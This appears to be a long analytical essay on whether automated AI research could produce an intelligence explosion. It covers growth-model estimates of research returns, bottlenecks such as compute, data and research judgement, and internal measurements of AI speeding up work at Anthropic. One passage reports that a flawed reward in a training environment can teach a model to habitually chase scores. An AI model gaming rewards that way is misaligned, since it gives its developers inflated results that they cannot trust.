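With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8. Each doubling now takes 7% longer than the last, and the eleventh takes a year. The total time grows without limit as the doublings continue, so the model never produces a runaway.

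| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 31 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 60 months |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 84 months |

Even the last row, described as "fading," shows a thousandfold gain in seven years, which is extremely fast by the standards of any other technology. So r matters less for the next few years than for what happens after them.

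Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition as a total elasticity above 1. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Here, the question is how much dA/dt changes when A rises by 1%. The existing stock of ideas contributes a change of (1 − β)%. The AI researchers contribute another λ%, since there are 1% more of them. The total is

1 − β + λ,

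which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, and so when r is above 1. It is 1.25 in the first worked example and 0.9 in the second. Without the AI researchers, only 1 − β remains, and Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates for software and AI put this below 1. Better algorithms alone don't make progress accelerate.

Their version also covers the period when AI does only part of the research. In that period, r multiplied by the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% rise in A has to be above 1. If people still do so much of the work that effort rises by only 0.5%, r has to be above 2.

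### Estimates of r

r can be above 1 even when research productivity falls. Thorstad's main example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The number doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell 18-fold over the same period, so keeping up the pace took 18 times as much research effort, or about four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about 5. Some of the extra effort was equipment, so the figure for labour alone would be lower. Progress in chips didn't become explosive despite the high r because companies had to hire people to do the research instead of having the chips do it.

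In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for AI from the history of three subfields. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only one excludes values below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already concluded that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

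Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how fast progress might become after full automation:

1. They average the central estimates across the subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.
2. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last.
3. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency.
4. The growth rate has to rise tenfold, which takes about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine, which take 17 months.

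Within about a year and a half, AI would therefore progress as much every five weeks as it now does in a year. Chan and colleagues say this holds only if r stays at these levels and no other bottleneck appears.

The average λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution. It means that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas the usual version of the model caps λ at 1 because extra researchers tend to duplicate work. If λ is lowered to 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls to 0.99 and progress doesn't accelerate. If both are lowered so that r stays the same, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17, because the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between the two exponents as well as their ratio. The second correction is probably fairer, since the ratio is easier to estimate from historical data than either exponent separately.

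A simpler method also gives unstable results. Cunningham and colleagues show that when efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Most of the estimates of efficiency gains they collect are between threefold and tenfold a year, but one is only 2.5-fold for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. r is 0.9 if efficiency triples while effort grows as fast as the stock of chips, and 3.3 if efficiency grows tenfold while effort only doubles. Laboratories could narrow this range considerably by publishing how they divide their research budgets between people and compute.

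Chan and colleagues list several other ways the estimates could be wrong. Compute grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to better algorithms may have come from larger training runs, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people named on published papers, who may not be the ones responsible for the progress. Economists have also tested the model mainly on growth of a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it still works at rates many times higher.

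### How quickly the loop can turn

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the form of the equation, which treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, a laboratory benefits only after it has found a better method, trained a model with it and put the model to work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

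He proves that capability can run away to infinity only if it grows without limit as the rounds continue and the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. A model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both conditions. In it, computers double in speed in two years, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the total never exceeds four years. But if the rounds shorten more slowly, lasting one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit and capability does not reach infinity in a finite time.

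However large the gain per round, capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds get shorter. If every round took three months and squared capability, it would go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 within a year. In the fourth round, capability would double about every 11 days, and the doubling time would keep falling towards zero. But only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so capability would always be finite, and a falling doubling time is therefore not enough to show that a runaway is coming.

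Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A new technology for making chips takes decades and a better method of initial training takes months. An agent's harness can change in seconds, but rewriting the harness around a fixed model soon stops helping. He finds a different course plausible:

- At first, human research sets the pace and growth is exponential.
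- As AI takes over, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential.
- Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a new and much steeper exponential.
- Capability finally levels off as it approaches some limit.

This counts against an explosion in Cunningham and colleagues' strict sense, but not in Chan and colleagues' sense, which requires only years of progress within months. Ord himself warns that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade's progress.

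The generation time is still a problem for Chan and colleagues' 17-month figure, because in their calculation the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks. If a full training run takes months, a laboratory could keep to that schedule only by finding improvements that don't need a full run, or by getting several doublings out of each run.

Ord also shows that nobody can confirm or rule out a runaway by measuring returns over a limited period, unless they already know the form of the equation. A runaway depends on returns at every stage, and high returns at one stage can give way to low ones later. Thorstad made much the same point about Chalmers's use of Turing. Ord's point applies equally to sceptics, since a low r today could rise.

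### Naam's critique and the choice of scale

The futurist Ramez Naam expects AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology, but not to explode soon. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons: AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability brings a smaller speedup, faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money, and there is no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

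In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026), he doubts that large teams of AI agents add as much as many people believe. In the growth model, this is a claim that λ is low. A thousand times as many researchers make 178 times as much progress if λ is 0.75, but only about eight times as much if λ is 0.3. Estimates that millions of AI researchers could work in one company's data centres are therefore of little use for predicting progress without an estimate of λ.

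His claim about exponential resources depends on the scale he uses for progress, because the same progress can show sharply diminishing returns on one scale and none on another. One of his measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Thorstad similarly argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Chess progress is usually measured in Elo ratings, which Ord points out are the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength. If one player is twice as strong as another, the stronger player's odds of winning are two to one. A steady rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in strength. The Epoch index works in much the same way, since a fixed number of points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task on a given benchmark by a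 fixed factor.

Thorstad reasonably replies that transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Anyone who prefers a scale that yields such large numbers has to show that it measures something important, such as the ability to design better AI.

Changing the scale doesn't weaken Naam's other arguments as much. A straight line on a logarithmic scale still means a constant growth rate. If he is right that the line hasn't bent upwards, progress has been fast but hasn't accelerated in the way the growth model requires. The strength of the loop doesn't depend on the scale. It is the effect of better algorithms on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research effort. Stretching the capability scale makes the first number larger and the second smaller by the same factor, so the product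 stays the same.

The figure of five to ten is therefore only as reliable as the data behind it. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam uses, find a much smaller gap in their own rough calculation, with a return of 9% where 15% would be enough. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

Even if Naam's figure is right, it applies to a loop in which people still do much of the work. Suppose r is 1.5 and the loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it needs to accelerate. In that case, a 1% gain in efficiency currently adds only about 0.1% to research effort. In the simple version of the model, full automation would raise that to 1%, and the loop would be strong enough without any change in how hard ideas are to find. To show that even fully automated research would not accelerate, he would need evidence that r is below 1.

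Smith reports one attempt to provide it. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. This means only that β is above zero, which the growth model allows for at any r. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years because it could practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. If he is right, full automation could come soon. But his comparison concerns how good AI will become at research, and r also depends on how much is left to discover.

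## Bottlenecks that could slow self-improvement

In the growth model, progress depends only on research labour and earlier discoveries. Real AI research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on and time for training runs to finish. If a laboratory had 100 times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for results. A bottleneck is an input that AI labour can't replace and that therefore limits the pace of progress.

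### How far labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and a lab responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula to combine research compute, K, and labour, L, into research effort:

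F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The number γ is the weight on compute. Suppose it is one half, both inputs start at 1, and labour then rises to 100 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 2, the exponents inside the brackets are ½, and research effort rises about 30-fold:

F = (½ × 1 + ½ × √100)² = 5.5² ≈ 30.

If σ is ½, the exponents inside the brackets are −1, and effort doesn't even double:

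F = 1 / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) ≈ 1.98.

More labour shrinks the second term in the denominator, but the compute term stays at ½, so effort can never rise above 2.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, extra labour can speed up research only up to a ceiling. At 0.9, that ceiling is 512 times the original effort, which leaves room for years of progress within months. An explosion in that sense therefore depends partly on how far σ is below 1.

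### Compute for experiments

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

They then measured the compute input differently. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models may matter more than its total research compute. On this measure, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing.

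The two results differ because the price of compute rises or falls depending on how compute is defined. Wages made up a shrinking share of spending over the period. If the other input is raw compute, companies were shifting money towards something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when it is a good substitute for labour. If the other input is large experiments, companies were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising faster than wages, because the largest models kept growing. This suggests that companies couldn't do without large experiments.

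Neither estimate is solid, partly because there are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure that put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of its training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The higher estimate is also fragile, since a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89.

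The usual reply to the pessimistic result is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, a laboratory can run 1,000 times as many. Whitfill and Wu's conclusion doesn't change if this factor stays fixed, but automated researchers might find ways to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. Chan and colleagues note that extrapolation from very small scales is already possible for some purposes, though they still consider the evidence on compute mixed.

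Some methods are hard to test in small experiments because they become useful only at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The design might improve efficiency by 10% in a training run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in one of 10^25, so a small test would make it look hardly worth using.

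Such methods are one way growing compute may have inflated estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and compute grows only modestly in between. In another of his invented examples, a measured gain of 3.3-fold would have been 2.5-fold with constant compute. But correcting an error of that size would lower r by about a quarter, enough to bring an estimate of 1.2 below 1.

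Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the laboratory gets more compute. They also suggest that a shortage of compute might limit progress less than this case implies. Laboratories may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute each year, and if compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other methods.

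A middle position, proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Here σ is 1, and 100 times the labour with the same compute gives about 13 times the progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this formula to reconsider METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that as AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50%.

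AI systems that do research also use chips that experiments need. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't keep increasing that share without eventually running fewer experiments.

### What Anthropic's figures imply

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published unusually detailed figures about the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories slow down together. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that he thinks algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took fewer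 than 10^26 operations to train. But Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

If better algorithms drive most of the growth in AI capabilities, training runs don't have to keep getting larger. Full-size experiments would then stop needing more compute, which strengthens the case for an explosion. But compute would still be a limit, because with a fixed stock of chips, the number of these experiments would stay constant while the number of AI researchers grew.

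If compute is the most important input to research, past algorithmic progress depended on it too. Researchers found better methods while their supply of chips was growing quickly, so their record doesn't show how much they could have found with a fixed supply. The two parts of Kaplan's view are compatible, because a laboratory can use some of its compute to discover methods instead of using all of it to train larger models.

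Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project expect an explosion, but they also think limiting research compute would slow it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they propose capping the share of compute that companies spend on making models more capable. In their example, that share starts at 64%, and they roughly estimate that capping it at 15% from January 2027 would delay an explosion by a year.

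### Data and time

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People will also find it hard to demonstrate tasks to models that are better at them. Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically can ease both limits. AI research has many such tasks, more than fields where feedback is slower.

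Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. Filtering bad text out of the initial training set seems to be a gain that a laboratory can make only once. Tasks for reinforcement learning are easier to produce in quantity, and AI could help design them, but somebody has to check them. Kaplan reports that Anthropic uses thousands of these training environments, and that with intensive training, a flawed reward in just one can teach a model to habitually chase scores.

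Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues put the longest runs at three months or more. More efficient algorithms can shorten a run, but a laboratory has to use some of the time saved to train a better model.

Developers can avoid part of the wait by continuing to improve a model after its initial training, and Kaplan's figures show that the gains can be large. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released over eight months, were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were also nearly equal at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. These gains came from methods that were new at the time, and nobody knows how often a laboratory can repeat such gains before it needs a better base model.

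### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly, while people do the other 10% at their usual speed. The project then takes a tenth as long as before, and faster AI can't shorten it further. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

The limit is looser if people can move from the automated tasks to the rest, and if more work on one task partly makes up for less on another. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows that unlimited AI labour can then multiply research output by at most

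(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Here σ measures how well research tasks replace one another. If they can't do so at all, σ is 0 and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, with a ceiling of 10 at 90% automation. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and 370 when it can do 90%.

In Tadepalli's model, AI never does every task, but progress can still run away if both the ceiling and the amount of AI labour that existing chips can supply more than double each time the total research done so far doubles. Without that extra labour, automating more tasks only spreads the same chips more thinly.

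He estimates from recent trends that each doubling of research doubles the ceiling 3.45 times and the supply of AI labour 1.07 times. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes values below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The supply of AI labour is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. The result depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

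The estimate for the ceiling is probably too reassuring. Tadepalli uses the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, to infer how quickly AI is taking over research. A short task could still need judgement that AI lacks. His model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so 49% would be too high if those shortages were serious.

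Partial automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon fades. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system with two necessary processes, each accounting for half the cost. If AI makes one of them almost free, efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on that process gains almost nothing. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, code that already gets 50% of the possible performance from a chip can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of network.

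### Research judgement

Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, considers the intuition of the best few researchers the scarcest input. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects friction to grow as laboratories add agents and compute. He predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, though he doesn't say on what scale.

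His argument has three parts:

- Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging the model elsewhere. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance.
- Extra agents add less and less. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone for 300.
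- People decide who gets the compute. Lambert doubts that any company will hand over billions of dollars' worth to agents working alone.

He recalls that automated network design, known as AutoML, raised similar hopes but never changed his work as a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to produce the new approaches that would let AI learn continuously or model the physical world.

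Tadepalli supports part of this by noting that, in the simple growth model, enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe, so a million mediocre AI researchers may contribute much less than the model predicts.

But judgement limits the pace only while models lack it. Lambert's researcher who can't supervise 300 agents could delegate the job to a model that can. Lambert replies that models will run out of good ideas for their agents too, but this is a prediction about future models, and how people manage today's models can't settle it. There is some evidence against his prediction. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for its 2025 models. But choosing the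 next step in a project is easier than deciding what the project should be, so the finding doesn't resolve his doubt about entirely new approaches.

### Better benchmarks and a changed world

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become ever faster at designing training methods while its ability to run a hospital ward improved slowly, perhaps for lack of data about hospitals. Such an acceleration would probably also bring rapid advances in software and mathematics, where results are easy to check. It could spread further if, for example, a narrow system discovered how to learn from very few examples.

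The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI's economic effects will take decades, even if its methods improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that progress in AI methods, the development of products and their spread through the economy each have their own speed limits. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to reorganise both buildings and work to suit them.

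They have not dismissed self-improvement since then. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with *AI 2027* authors, whose scenario has AI research speeding up explosively. Both sides agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

Their argument about adoption applies less to AI laboratories, where the people who build a new tool can use it the same day. A hospital first has to test the tool, train its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. So the argument gives good reason to expect a delay between an explosion in AI research and its effects elsewhere, but not to rule out the explosion. Chan and colleagues likewise accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

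Slow adoption of AI could hold back research by limiting the money for chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that if progress depends on more compute, even small obstacles to using AI would reduce companies' revenue and so their ability to expand. Political resistance can limit expansion more directly. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

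## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

If bottlenecks were already limiting AI research, a laboratory could give AI more and more of its work without progressing any faster. By late 2026 there was enough evidence from inside the laboratories to start checking whether this is happening, but it is hard to interpret because each common measure captures something other than the pace of research.

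### Four measures and their weaknesses

The most quoted measure is METR's time horizon. METR gives the same tasks to people and to models, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. It then fits a curve for each model, which in a simple form is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore fails about half the tasks that take a person 12 hours. If b is 1, it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of three hours or less. The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, and the model may finish a 12-hour task in minutes.

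Anthropic used this measure in its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about 1.5 hours, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Anthropic concludes that progress is accelerating, because the horizon now doubles every four months instead of every seven. Across these three models, however, growth slowed from more than 20-fold in the first year to eightfold in the second. A trend through many models is better evidence than three points, but the result depends on which models are chosen.

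Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was also near the upper end of what METR's tasks could measure, so METR could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours. Most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check, which makes models look more useful than they are. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' solutions that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests.

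In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

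The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts many benchmarks on one scale. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, choosing the numbers so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

fits the real scores as closely as possible. An easy benchmark separates weak models and a hard one separates strong models, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. But it inherits the faults of its benchmarks. If a company trains its models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, their index rises more than their usefulness does. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

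Anyone who uses the index to show an acceleration also has to choose when it began, and Anthropic's April 2026 estimates are sensitive to that choice. If the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. If it began one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth becomes more than four times as fast.

The other two measures are simpler. Companies count how much of their code AI writes, but this doesn't measure whether the code advanced the research. They also ask staff about uplift, meaning how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and made them three times as fast. METR expects speed to overstate value, and people do often use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing by hand.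 When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

### The trial in which developers misjudged AI

Self-reports had a bad reputation by then because of an experiment METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower.

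Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, attributes part of the error to the developers' inexperience with AI tools, an explanation that doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. The trial also used far weaker models than those of 2026. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, but not that AI slows programmers down today.

METR later collected newer data on how AI speeds up developers, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents as part of its work on AI research. But METR could no longer run a proper trial, which is the most reliable method. Kwa reports that AI now helped developers so much that their preference for using it ruled out an experiment in which they might have to work without it. Developers who gain the most from AI have the most reason to avoid such a trial, so one limited to willing participants would probably underestimate the effect.

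### What the companies report about themselves

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

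Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and code output rises by a factor M while their other work stays the same, a standard economic model gives an uplift of

U = M^β.

With half their time on coding, this is √8, or about 2.8.

The uplift comes out between 2.75 and 3.1 whether code is a good or poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would shift their time to other work as coding got faster, so producing eight times the code would take a speedup of about 23-fold per hour of coding. If it is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time on code, and a fourfold speedup would be enough. The eightfold increase rules out the tightest kind of bottleneck within a researcher's job, where code can't substitute for other work at all, because even infinitely fast coding could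 then only double the amount of code.

But this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. Correcting for this, and for AI helping less with the most important code, brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. His best guess is 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

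Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, for the fourfold figure to be true, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls this very unlikely.

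Anthropic tested research judgement by finding moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, such as following a wrong lead about why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. Over 129 such moments, Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April.

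Anthropic chose these moments because the human's decision left room for improvement, so even a mediocre alternative might often have looked better. On another 127 moments, where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude also judged whether Claude's choice was better than the human's. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure because both models faced the same moments.

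Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it doesn't show how much faster real training would become. Anthropic also sets the goal and the scoring in advance, and says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals itself.

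OpenAI's claims are harder to turn into a rate. The "automated research intern" it announced in September 2026 was a goal it had set itself, not a measured speedup. Its internal coding models' share of research compute rose a hundredfold, which reflects how much the company relies on AI but doesn't measure how much faster its research goes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the most thorough outside study, working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures.

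METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

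When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Including unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change of pace look more likely. A loop in which AI improves AI should produce a lasting change, whereas a single jump could come from one good idea.

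METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers this very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the first speedup in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This finding doesn't rule out Tadepalli's objection that Anthropic may have given its researchers more compute because AI had made them more productive, since that objection concerns compute for experiments.

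METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the assessment's most direct contribution to the dispute about bottlenecks, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can examine the index figures, but they have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust.

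### From twofold progress to tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argued the next day that a doubling implies far more than it seems to. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute keeps growing at the old rate and total growth doubles, progress in algorithms has to more than double. Cotra puts it at 2.5 to 3 times the old rate, and allows for 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.
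2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If they matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. With no extra compute, labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. To keep up the new pace, AI has to help more and more, since the number of human researchers is growing no faster than before. After several months of this, Cotra estimates, the uplift has to be about tenfold.

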